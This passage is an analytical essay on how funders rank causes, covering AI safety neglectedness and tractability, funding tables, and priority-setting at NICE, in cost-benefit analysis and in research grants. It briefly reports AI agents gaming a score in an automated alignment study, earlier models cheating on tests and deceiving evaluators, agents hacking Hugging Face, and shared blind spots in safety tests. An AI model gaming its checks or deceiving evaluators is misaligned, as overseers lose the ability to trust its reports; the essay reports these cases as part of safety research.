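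A reader replied that the formula already allows for this, because the first money solves very little and the problem therefore scores low on tractability. Šimčikas agreed, but he was writing for people who use the criteria informally. Another reader suggested scoring a grant of a particular size instead of the next dollar. If it costs $1 million to get a field started, ten $100,000 grants to ten new fields might all fail where one $1 million grant would succeed. Šimčikas calls set-up costs a minor argument, since funders also learn from a first attempt how promising the cause is.

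Some problems also have a threshold, so work on them yields almost no benefit until the whole job is done. *Against neglectedness*, an EA Forum essay by Sacha, gives the examples of eradicating a disease and making advanced AI safe if any flaw would be fatal. Sacha argues that every hour of necessary work on such a problem is worth the same, so diminishing returns hardly matter.

That would be correct if people knew how much work the job required. Suppose instead that the total needed is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between $10 million and $100 billion. Raising total spending from $10 million to $100 million then gives a 25% chance of success. Raising it from $10 billion to $100 billion also adds 25 percentage points, but at 1,000 times the cost. Cotton-Barratt had already concluded in earlier work on problems of unknown difficulty that expected benefits are often roughly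 logarithmic in spending, even when there is only one problem to solve.

People may neglect a problem because it is hard to solve. Ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health and very few institutes study how to prevent it, but 80,000 Hours notes that many scientists think it is very hard to solve. Neglect is a better sign of a promising problem when other people don't value the result. Someone who cares ten times as much as the average person about future generations should expect about ten times the impact from helping them, by their own standards. Much of the longtermist case for AI safety depends on this argument, which gives a donor with only average concern for future generations no reason to fund AI safety.

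Early spending may also create opportunities for later donors. thezvi (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, recalls struggling to find worthy applications in 2021 as an adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly supports work on AI risk. Worthy applications were abundant in 2024 and even more so in 2025. If the stock of projects were fixed, we would expect the opposite, though this is one adviser's experience of one fund, and more money attracts more applicants. *Neglectedness is overrated* makes a related argument that extra support for mainstream social movements may speed up a change already under way.

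In politics, more money can make things worse. In *The Flood*, Leicht warns that only a few advocacy groups in Washington are ready to absorb new AI safety money, and that pouring it into them too visibly could provoke a backlash against the whole issue. The logarithmic rule doesn't allow for this, because it assumes an extra dollar always does some good.

### Is the heuristic worth keeping?

Sacha would drop neglectedness altogether, partly because returns should fall more slowly on large problems. There is far more to do in building a robust system of global governance than in eliminating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. Total spending is also a poor guide to useful spending. Sacha found that four of the 76 British animal charities on a Wikipedia list seemed to focus on factory farming, so total spending by animal charities would make factory farming look much less neglected than it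 was. Campaigns for and against nuclear power partly cancel out, but a scorer would count both as effort on climate change.

One commenter defended neglectedness as a criterion, arguing that in a crowded field someone else would probably have done the same work. Sacha answered that this depends on how many people the field has relative to how many it needs. A field with a third of the people it needs leaves more undone than one with half, even if it employs far more people. Sacha added that if people chose causes as sensibly as they choose projects, a crowd would be a sign of a good cause. The commenter replied that people choose causes much less carefully, which is the reason to compare causes at all. Someone replying on behalf of 80,000 Hours accepted that such complications probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change, but didn't think they reversed the ranking.

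Another commenter tested the formula on a village where each person has already received $2,000 in cash. Each person gets 5 units of benefit from the first $1,000, then 4, 3, 2 and 1 from each further $1,000, so the next $1,000 is worth 3. Solving the whole problem is worth 15 units, doubling the cash to $4,000 would solve a third of it, and $1,000 pays for half of that doubling. The formula therefore values the next $1,000 at 15 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 2.5 units. As with the 100 recruits, averaging over a doubling slightly understates the value of the first part.

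A short post in the EA Forum's *Cause prioritization* topic objects on more practical grounds that how much others spend is only indirect evidence of what more money would achieve, which is often easier to investigate directly. The world spends over $2 trillion a year on scientific research, yet Open Philanthropy's science program found and supported work on protein design that later won a Nobel Prize. Neglectedness is still useful as a first screen.

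### How much money and staff AI safety has

AI risk once easily passed a first screening for neglectedness. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites Ord's estimate that the world spent $10 million to $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020.

By contrast, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people). Coefficient Giving is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving.

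Estimates for most other funders come from the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), which describes many of its numbers as best guesses and may count some money twice. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round totaled $34 million, with 86% going to AI.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60 million | about $350 million, if the second half of the year matches the first |
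| Macroscopic | under $35 million | up to $100 million, possibly including other causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $29 million | $20–40 million |
| Lightcone Commons | not yet operating | about $20 million in its first round |

The 2026 column adds up to about $1.5 billion, roughly three times the 2025 total. Some of this will reach researchers later. For example, Coefficient's grants of more than $70 million to Redwood Research and $68 million to Epoch AI cover two and three years, respectively.

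The total also leaves out the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation plans to give at least $1 billion this year across life sciences, jobs, community programs and "A.I. resilience". Even the resilience program includes protecting young users and preparing for natural pandemics. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that an earlier $25 billion commitment to similar causes has no time frame.

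Government and company spending is harder to add up. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and that investors have put about $268 million into safety startups. If governments now spend as much as the philanthropists in the table, the total doubles to $3 billion, which lowers the neglectedness score by only 0.6 points.

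The *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety in 2025, 600 of them on technical work, up from 400 in total in 2022. The 2025 total includes 75 people at the UK institute, 50 at the European AI Office, and about 110 in safety and governance teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. If each person at the companies cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, those teams would cost about $110 million a year. The headcounts are rough estimates from organizations' websites, and they omit academics who work on safety outside organizations that call their work AI safety. *Safety Research & Resources*, a secondary source, attributes a broader estimate of "several thousand people" to 80,000 Hours.

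All of this is small compared with spending on AI itself. Cari Tuna, who with her husband Dustin Moskovitz provides most of Coefficient's money, says in Forbes India's *Change agents* that "hundreds of billions of dollars" are going into making AI more capable. Even if that means only $200 billion, the philanthropic total is under 1% of it. But the formula doesn't use this ratio, because it divides by what safety work receives. A tiny share may mean that the danger is growing faster than the work on it, which would affect importance or tractability, but it doesn't show that the best safety projects still lack funding.

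### What the growth does to AI's score

On the 80,000 Hours scale, the neglectedness score falls by twice the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which spending grows. If the whole field's spending had grown sixfold, as Coefficient's has since 2024, the score would fall by 1.6 points. A hundredfold rise lowers it by 4. Wiblin's score of 8 was based on spending of $10 million a year, and $1.5 billion gives a score of 3.6. The current headcount still gives about 6, but the lower of the two scores is used.

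If scale stays at 16 and solvability at 4, AI's total falls to 23.6. That is within the 20 to 24 range that 80,000 Hours' earlier estimates imply for factory farming, though funding for farm animals is growing too.

To offset the thirtyfold rise in spending from about $50 million in 2020, the product of importance and tractability would also have to have risen thirtyfold. Little of that could come from importance, because 80,000 Hours already put the risk at 10%, and even a doubling to 20% would add only 0.6 points. A doubling of effort would then have to solve about 15% of the problem, compared with the earlier estimate of 1%. The required increase is much smaller if AI safety still behaves like Wagner-Döbler's young fields, where progress grows with the square root of spending. In that case, a thirtyfold rise makes the next dollar only about 5.5 times less useful.

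Tractability has probably improved somewhat. A commenter on Šimčikas's post thought AI safety research was achieving little because nobody was yet building anything like a dangerous system. Researchers now have real failures to study, such as the multi-day hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, which Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate. We would need evidence about research progress, rather than spending figures, to tell whether tractability has improved anywhere near fifteenfold.

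Coefficient Giving also argues that money is more useful now than later because transformative AI may arrive within a few years. That is a good reason to make AI grants sooner. It strengthens the case for funding AI work over bed nets only to the extent that a short deadline leaves other funders less time to spend, which makes a dollar given today a larger share of all the money the problem will ever receive.

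The fall in value is also much smaller for workers than for donors. Coefficient reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its main constraint is staff time. One reply to Sacha proposed measuring effective resources as the square root of funding times the square root of talent. If benefits are logarithmic in that quantity, extra funding lowers the value of the next dollar but doesn't change the value of the next worker. A suitable researcher choosing a career can therefore reasonably use the staff score of 6, while a donor has to use the lower score.

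### Which spending should count

The spending and staff figures both include work that has little to do with catastrophe. The headcount includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, and a commenter who works there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. A donor who wants to prevent a catastrophe will find it easier to count only work aimed at catastrophic risks, as long as the solvability estimate covers the same work. The count should include relevant work by governments and companies, because a research result is just as useful whoever paid for it.

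Future spending matters too, because if another funder would pay for a project next year, a grant today only gets it funded a year sooner. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since listed, but he also suspects that existing safety funders' wealth depends heavily on AI companies' valuations.

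The field's total funding also hides large differences within it. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict, while governance received more money than its publications would predict. *Open Thread 451*, a September 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that billionaires have "most of the obvious things covered". It identifies gaps in funding for partisan organizations and political candidates, who can't accept some kinds of institutional money and still need small donors.

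## How can progress be estimated on a problem with no track record?

Tractability is the hardest of the three factors to estimate for AI. Evaluators can estimate the cost-effectiveness of bed nets from trials and past distributions. But nobody has yet built an AI system that is far more capable than people and reliably does what its developers intend, so there is no past success to base an estimate on. It is therefore hard to say whether doubling effort would solve 1% of the problem, as 80,000 Hours guesses, or the 15% needed to offset the growth in spending since 2020.

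### A model for problems of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty, D, and that none of it is solved until people have spent D on it, when all of it is. He has in mind one-off problems such as fusion power, where people don't know D even to the nearest order of magnitude. As a rough test, a problem fits this description if no tenfold range of amounts has more than about a 30% chance of containing D.

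The simplest way to represent this ignorance is to treat every order of magnitude as equally likely, within limits. Let x be the lowest plausible cost and y the highest. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is the share of the range covered so far, measured in logarithms:

ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x).

Suppose a solution might cost anything from $1 million to $1 trillion. That is six orders of magnitude, each with a one-in-six chance. If people have already spent $1 billion and failed, the first three are ruled out, and each of the other three now has a one-in-three chance. The lower limit no longer matters. Raising the total from z to a larger amount z′ then succeeds with probability

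ln(z′/z) ÷ ln(y/z).

The numerator depends only on the proportional increase. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion has a chance of success of ln 2 ÷ ln 1,000 = 0.693 ÷ 6.908, or about 10%. Adding $1 million to $1 billion is a 0.1% increase, so its chance is about 1 in 6,900.

The upper limit is a guess, and there may be no solution at any price. The result therefore has to be multiplied by p, the chance that a solution exists below the upper limit, given the failure so far. The table shows the chance that the second $1 billion succeeds.

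| Upper limit on cost | Solution certain to exist | 50% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 30% | 15% | 3% |
| $100 billion | 15% | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| $1,000 trillion | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

Raising the upper limit a thousandfold, from $1 trillion to $1,000 trillion, only halves the estimate, while cutting p to a tenth cuts the estimate to a tenth. Cotton-Barratt concludes that tractability may matter less than scale and neglectedness, unless a problem is impossible or clearly out of reach for now, like sending people to other stars. He adds a correction factor, θ, for the second case.

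The 1% that 80,000 Hours uses for AI corresponds to a 10% chance that some sum below $1 trillion would solve the problem. The 15% needed to offset the growth in spending corresponds to being certain that $100 billion would be enough, which is very hard to justify.

### Deadlines and other complications

The z in this model is all the money spent so far, whereas cause scores usually divide by spending per year. Cotton-Barratt connects the two by supposing that spending grows at a steady rate and that an extra dollar makes the solution arrive slightly sooner. The value of that dollar is then roughly

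annual benefit × p ÷ (annual spending × ln(y/z)).

For fusion, he supposes a benefit of $1 trillion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time spending has grown a hundredfold. The result is $22 of benefit per dollar.

AI safety differs because the solution has to be ready before the system that needs it. Suppose the field will have spent $10 billion by then. An extra $1 million today raises that final total by 0.01%, which has about a 1 in 69,000 chance of making the difference. A donor who divided the $1 million by the $1 billion spent so far would overestimate the effect tenfold. Early money can be worth more than this if it makes later research more productive.

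The fixed upper limit also has the odd implication that if people had spent $500 billion without success, the next doubling would be certain to work. A Pareto distribution avoids this, because every doubling has the same chance of success however much people have already spent. The chance that one more dollar solves the problem is α/z, where z is the amount already spent and α is a constant that reflects how hard such problems tend to be. An α of 0.15 gives each doubling about a 10% chance of success. However, it is harder to form an opinion about α than about a maximum cost.

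### Other ways to get a number

We could estimate α from past research if we knew which research to use. Open conjectures in mathematics seem to fit the model fairly well, since mathematicians have proved a roughly constant share each year while the number of mathematicians grew exponentially. But a collection of solved problems leaves out the ones that nobody has solved, and mathematicians can check a proof. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) observes that repeated testing corrects mistakes well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. Alignment looks more like psychology in this respect, and a mistake could be catastrophic before anyone corrects it.

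The rule of thumb that tractability rarely varies by more than a factor of 100 starts from the assumption that doubling the resources spent on a typical problem solves 10% of it. If a problem were ten times less tractable, ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, would solve only 10% of it, and most solvable problems should be more tractable than that. If it were ten times more tractable, a single doubling would solve it completely, and important problems that easy are rarely still unsolved. Tractability should therefore usually fall between 1% and 100% of the problem solved per doubling. 80,000 Hours' figure for AI is at the bottom of this range.

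So if the argument applies to AI, 1% is more likely to be too low than too high. But the argument assumes roughly logarithmic returns, a problem that is solvable in principle, and some plan for solving it. No one has a plan for achieving teleportation, and it may be impossible even in principle. Pessimists doubt that alignment meets these last two conditions, so the argument is unlikely to persuade them.

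Experts can also estimate directly how the risk responds to effort. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, thinks existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, given political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety work. He calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try". To turn this into a tractability score, we also need the risk without that effort and the number of doublings involved. With invented figures of 35% and five doublings, each doubling would remove 5.6 percentage points, or 16% of the original risk. Some of that reduction would come from agreements between governments, which research grants don't fund.

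Another approach is to estimate how much risk one more researcher averts. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, as these simple calculations show.

| Assumption | Risk averted per researcher (chances in a million) |
|---|---|
| The risk is 10%, and doubling a field of 1,000 removes 1% of it | 1 |
| Growth from 350 to 10,000 people removes 10 percentage points, in a straight line | 10 |
| Growth from 1 to 100,000 people removes 20 points, logarithmically, and the field has 1,100 | 16 |
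| The same, but the field has 350 | 50 |
| A field of 350 has removed 10 points in total | 286 |

The last figure is an average, so it probably overstates what a newcomer would add. It also doesn't show the large differences between researchers. If a tenth of them produce 90% of the benefit, the median researcher averts only about 31 in a million. More importantly, every row depends on a guess about the effect of the whole field.

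Simple mistakes can matter just as much. In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) credited the forecasting group Samotsvety with a 0.75% estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe. The group's 2022 estimate was 25%, about 33 times as high. Hazem has corrected the error and now endorses the post only as an illustration of skeptical assumptions.

### What recent research adds

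Until recently, AI safety had produced few results to check these guesses against. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving concluded that better AI models were making empirical safety work more tractable. It thought a shortage of money and talent had replaced a lack of useful research paradigms as the main obstacle. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, θ had risen because researchers now had approaches worth trying.

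Coefficient acted on this view in 2025 by more than tripling its technical safety grants, which had totaled $46 million the year before. The increase shows that the funder believed its assessment, but it doesn't measure what the research achieved.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner provide more direct evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten kinds of misbehavior to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open-weight model, and built on whatever scored best. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it significantly damaged the small model's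 general abilities.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced misbehavior in nearly all of the longer simulated conversations. The improvements were often partial. In side tests on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% to 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

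Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people attempted. This comparison is less informative than it sounds because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities.

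Running an agent's AI model took about $4 of computing an hour, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. If automation eliminated half the cost of solving alignment, each future dollar would go twice as far. In the model, that is worth at most one extra doubling, or 10 percentage points with a $1 trillion limit. If the other half of the cost were for work the agents couldn't do, even cheaper agents wouldn't increase that gain.

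### Measurable failures and the risk itself

The agents succeeded on problems with a score to improve, which Chen and colleagues chose deliberately. They acknowledge that some dangerous failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Other failures may appear only after days of autonomous work, which makes each experiment slow. The agents needed monitoring even on problems with benchmarks. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

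The same limit applies to the most ambitious test, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the Opus model scored 65% on an automated behavioral audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet had been trying to raise that score.

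Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that researchers can't directly measure whether an advanced AI system would do serious harm. Nobody can safely put such a system where it could do that harm and wait to see what it does. Researchers instead have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply.

Combining the proxies is another source of error. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous system 10% of the time. All three will miss it once in 1,000 cases if their errors are independent, but once in 10 if they share the same blind spot. A developer who wrongly assumed independence would therefore underestimate the chance of a miss a hundredfold. Automated research could make this worse, because agents that share training data and methods may share blind spots too. Training them to satisfy human reviewers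 also tends to leave the errors that reviewers don't notice.

This weakens Cotton-Barratt's model as well as the experimental evidence. The model's updates on failure depend on the assumption that people would recognize a solution if they had one, but in alignment they might think they had a solution when they didn't.

Researchers who agree about today's models still disagree about what to expect from later ones. *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's Jan Leike, says the problem increasingly looks solvable, though it notes that some earlier models cheated on tests and deceived evaluators. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, also says most current models are pretty well aligned, but predicts that the hard part will come later. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* calls work on the problem "tractable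 and neglected".

The recent results are a reason to raise p, the chance that a solution exists at a feasible cost. With a $1 trillion limit, raising p from 10% to 50% would raise the value of a doubling from 1% to 5%. A few percent therefore seems easier to defend than 1%, but 15% has little support because the strongest results concern failures that researchers already know how to measure.

### Work that makes matters worse

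All these estimates assume that extra work does no harm. But safety research can make AI systems more useful, since customers want models that follow instructions, and companies may then deploy them sooner. A flawed safety assessment could also lead a developer to release a system it would otherwise have held back. The danger is greatest if alignment is very hard, because research may then remove the visible failures and leave the serious ones.

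Suppose doubling the effort has a 90% chance of cutting the risk by 10% and a 10% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 9% − 1% = 8%, so the possibility of harm makes little difference. If the chance of harm is 45%, the expected reduction falls to 1%, and above 50% the extra work increases the risk in expectation. The 100-fold rule doesn't account for harm, because it limits how much the size of an effect varies and assumes that the effect is positive.

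The amount of safety work a donation adds is likely to vary between projects. Companies have commercial reasons to fund research that makes their products more obedient, so a donor who pays for it may mostly be funding work that would have happened anyway. More theoretical research has less immediate commercial use, so a donation is more likely to fund additional work, but the results are harder to check.

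## How do health services, governments and research funders choose what to pay for?

Public bodies were choosing between very different projects long before cause-prioritization frameworks existed, and they do it with much larger budgets. Health services compare treatments by how many years of healthy life each provides for the money spent. Finance ministries assign a monetary value to as many of a project's effects as they can. Research funders can seldom use either method because nobody can measure a discovery in advance, so they rely on the judgment of specialists.

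### Health: a price for a healthy year

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises which new medicines the National Health Service (NHS) in England should pay for. Suppose a drug costs £14,000 more per patient than current treatment and adds half a year of healthy life. A NICE committee would compare its cost of £28,000 per QALY with a threshold. According to NICE, the threshold for new medicines is now £25,000 to £35,000, with a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000 for ultra-rare diseases. The standard range was £20,000 to £30,000 until 31 March 2026, the date given in the UK government's *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes* (2026).

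The NHS has a legal duty to fund what NICE recommends, normally within three months, as the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025) explains. Money spent on a new drug can't pay for other care, so many health economists think NICE's threshold should equal what it costs the NHS to produce a year of healthy life elsewhere. NICE adopted the old range in 2004 because it matched its committees' past decisions and seemed a reasonable compromise, not because it reflected that cost.

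*Population-health impact of new drugs* (Naci, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) estimated the net health effect of 183 drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. The drugs gave 19.8 million patients an extra 3.75 million QALYs for £75.1 billion. The health department assumes that existing NHS services produce one QALY for every £15,000 spent. On that assumption, the same money would have produced 5 million QALYs through those services, so the drugs caused a net loss of 1.25 million.

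The new drugs cost about £20,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) on average, so whether the result is a net health gain or loss depends on whether the NHS's other care costs more or less than that per QALY.

| Assumed NHS cost per QALY | QALYs displaced | Net effect of the drugs |
|---|---|---|
| £13,000 | 5.8 million | −2.0 million |
| £15,000 | 5.0 million | −1.25 million |
| £20,000 | 3.8 million | about zero |
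| £25,000 | 3.0 million | +0.75 million |

Nobody observes which clinic loses money when NICE approves a drug. *There is no evidence that NICE approvals cause harm* (2025) objects that the study assumes harm from any drug that costs more than £15,000 per QALY. The £15,000 figure comes from research that compares spending and death rates across 152 areas of England. Zamora and Towse (2023), in *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England*, point out that only 11 of the 23 clinical areas have usable mortality data. One assumption about how to allocate unexplained spending lowered an early estimate from £18,317 to £12,936, and other plausible assumptions give £20,000 to £30,000.

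That reasonably defends the old range but gives no reason to raise it. *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) says the increase followed pressure from the US government in trade negotiations. It cites an estimate that every extra £1 billion a year spent on new medicines displaces nearly 120,000 QALYs. This implies about £8,300 per QALY, well below the £13,000 the paper gives elsewhere. At £13,000, the loss would be nearer 77,000 QALYs.

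The health department argues that elected ministers should be able to weigh investment and trade as well as health. The Office of Health Economics, a research body founded by the drug industry's trade association, says in *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* that they arguably should, but wants independent evidence behind any future change. Ministers can legitimately trade some health for exports, but they need to know how much health they would be giving up, and the new threshold doesn't show this.

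Poorer countries can rarely afford to appraise every drug. *Disease Control Priorities*, the source of the early health data behind effective altruism, gives them a starting list. Its third edition groups 218 interventions into 21 packages and identifies a smaller set for the poorest countries. It also considers whether a treatment protects families from ruinous medical bills, which cost per DALY does not measure.

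Funders of health research need a different method because they don't know a study's cost per healthy year. The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) developed one in which many researchers propose questions and then score each one on five criteria. These are usually whether a study could answer the question, whether the resulting treatment would work, whether health systems could deliver it, how much disease it could prevent, and whether it would help the worst off. Scorers give 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 for unsure, and the organizers average the answers, sometimes with weights chosen by patients or officials.

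CHNRI averages scores, so a low score on one criterion reduces the total less than it would under the multiplication used for causes. A study that fails completely on one criterion can still score 80%, even if that criterion is whether anyone could deliver the treatment. The standard criteria also omit the cost of the study and the money already going to the question. A funder with CHNRI's list of good questions therefore still has to work out which are good value.

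### Government: pricing lives and time

Cost-benefit analysis puts every effect of a policy into money and recommends the policy if the benefits exceed the costs. To include deaths, economists use the *value of a statistical life*, which they infer from what people accept for small risks. Suppose workers in a dangerous job earn $1,000 a year more than similar workers and face an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Ten thousand of them together receive $10 million for one expected death:

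$1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10 million.

If preventing one death is valued at $10 million, a safety rule that prevents eight deaths and costs $60 million has a net benefit of $20 million. The US Department of Transportation used a value of $13.7 million for 2024. Estimating this value from the extra pay workers receive for riskier jobs assumes that they know the risks and have other jobs to choose from. Richer people also pay more to avoid the same risk, so the estimates are lower in poorer countries, and an analyst who applied local values worldwide would direct safety spending toward the rich.

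Many benefits arrive years after the costs, so analysts discount future benefits and harms. A harm of size H that occurs in t years has a present value of H ÷ (1 + r)^t, where r is the annual discount rate. Over a century, the choice of rate can affect the result more than anything else in the analysis.

| Annual rate | Present value of $1 million of harm in 100 years |
|---|---|
| 1% | $370,000 |
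| 1.5% | $226,000 |
| 2% | $138,000 |
| 3.5% | $32,000 |
| 7% | $1,150 |

US regulators long discounted future costs and benefits at 3% and 7% a year. The Biden administration moved to 2% in 2023, and the Trump administration restored the older guidance in 2025. Lowering the rate from 7% to 2% makes a harm a century away count about 120 times as much.

The British Treasury's standard discount rate of 3.5% has three components: 2% because future people should be richer and so gain less from an extra pound, 0.5% for impatience, and 1% for the chance that a catastrophe wipes out the project's returns. Future wealth is a good reason to discount money, but it doesn't make a death less bad, so the Treasury uses 1.5% for health and life. Many philosophers also reject impatience as a reason to give later generations less weight. The allowance for catastrophe is odd because 1% a year compounds to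 a 63% chance over a century. It covers more than extinction, but an analyst can't treat it as fixed when judging a policy meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Health agencies also use different discount rates. *Prediction of Relapse Using Digital Technology in People in Recovery*, which evaluates an app, follows NICE's standard method and discounts both costs and healthy years at 3.5% a year. Dutch guidelines use 3% for costs and 1.5% for healthy years, which *Cost-Effectiveness of Metoclopramide, Paracetamol, and Ceftriaxone for the Prevention of Infections* applies to stroke patients. At these rates, a healthy year gained in 2126 would count about seven times as much in the Netherlands as in England.

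Uncertainty about the right discount rate is a reason to give the distant future more weight. If 1% and 7% are equally likely to be correct, the average present value of the $1 million harm is about $185,000, which corresponds to a rate of 1.7%. Using the average rate of 4% would give about $20,000. The economist Martin Weitzman made this argument, and it's one reason the British Treasury lowers its rate for effects more than 30 years away.

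The Copenhagen Consensus, founded by the political scientist Bjørn Lomborg, applies cost-benefit analysis to world problems and comes closest to the way philanthropists compare causes. In 2004, specialists wrote papers on ten problems, critics replied to each, and eight economists ranked proposals for spending an imaginary $50 billion. HIV prevention came first, followed by nutritional supplements, freer trade and malaria control. Three climate proposals ranked last.

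Much of the dispute over the climate result was about discounting, because William Cline's paper used a far lower discount rate than its critics favored. Jeffrey Sachs, an economist who advised the United Nations on poverty, also objected that the budget was far too small for the problems. The exercise published its estimates and the replies, so readers could see where the ranking came from. But it ranked specific proposals, so a poor result for three carbon policies doesn't show that climate change as a whole is a poor cause.

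### Science: judgment, burden and chance

Most research agencies ask specialists to review proposals and a panel to rank them. Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon (1981), in *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review*, tested how much the result depends on who the reviewers are. They sent new reviewers 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already judged, half of which it had funded. The new reviews would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions, compared with half if the choice had been random.

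Elizabeth Pier and colleagues found even less agreement in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018). In their study, 43 experienced reviewers assessed 25 cancer proposals in panels modeled on those of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Two reviewers' ratings of the same proposal were no more alike than ratings of two different proposals. But all 25 had eventually won NIH funding, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with each other, and they would probably have agreed more about bad ones.

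Review scores partly predict how productive a grant will be. In *Big names or big ideas*, Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) analyzed over 130,000 funded NIH grants and found that a score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Ferric Fang and colleagues (2016) reanalyzed only the grants scored in the top fifth, where most funding decisions fall, and found that the scores predicted very little.

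A funder also has to divide money between fields, and reviewers of single proposals can give little help with that. *The relation between funding by the National Institutes of Health and the burden of disease* (Cary Gross and colleagues, 1999) compared research budgets for 29 diseases with several measures of harm. DALYs explained 39% of the variation in funding. AIDS and breast cancer received more than their burden predicted, and chronic lung disease received less.

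Such gaps between burden and funding are a reason to investigate, but they don't prove that the money is misallocated. The formula for causes puts the value of the next dollar at V × tractability ÷ R. A funder achieves the most overall when this value is equal for every disease, so R should be proportional to V × tractability. Funding in proportion to burden is therefore correct only if doubling research would solve the same share of each disease.

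If panels can't distinguish between close candidates, a funder could draw lots. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has done this since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, worth NZ$150,000 each. A panel checks that each proposal is workable and could be transformative, and the council picks winners at random from those that pass. In a survey of applicants by Mengyao Liu and colleagues (*The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, 2020), 63% accepted the method for these grants but only 40% accepted it for other kinds. The British Academy began a trial of a similar method for small grants in 2022 and reported more applicants from groups and universities it had rarely funded.

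These trials show that partial lotteries are practical and that many researchers tolerate them. They haven't yet shown whether the winners produce better or worse research. A lottery also doesn't save much effort if everyone still writes a full proposal. In 2012, Australian researchers spent an estimated 550 working years on 3,727 applications to one agency, which funded about a fifth of them.

### Ranking the risks from AI

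The largest recent attempt to rank AI risks against each other also relied on specialist judgment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports an MIT-led survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 participants completed all three.

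For each of 24 risks, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Catastrophic meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These were the five risks with the highest average severity:

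| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
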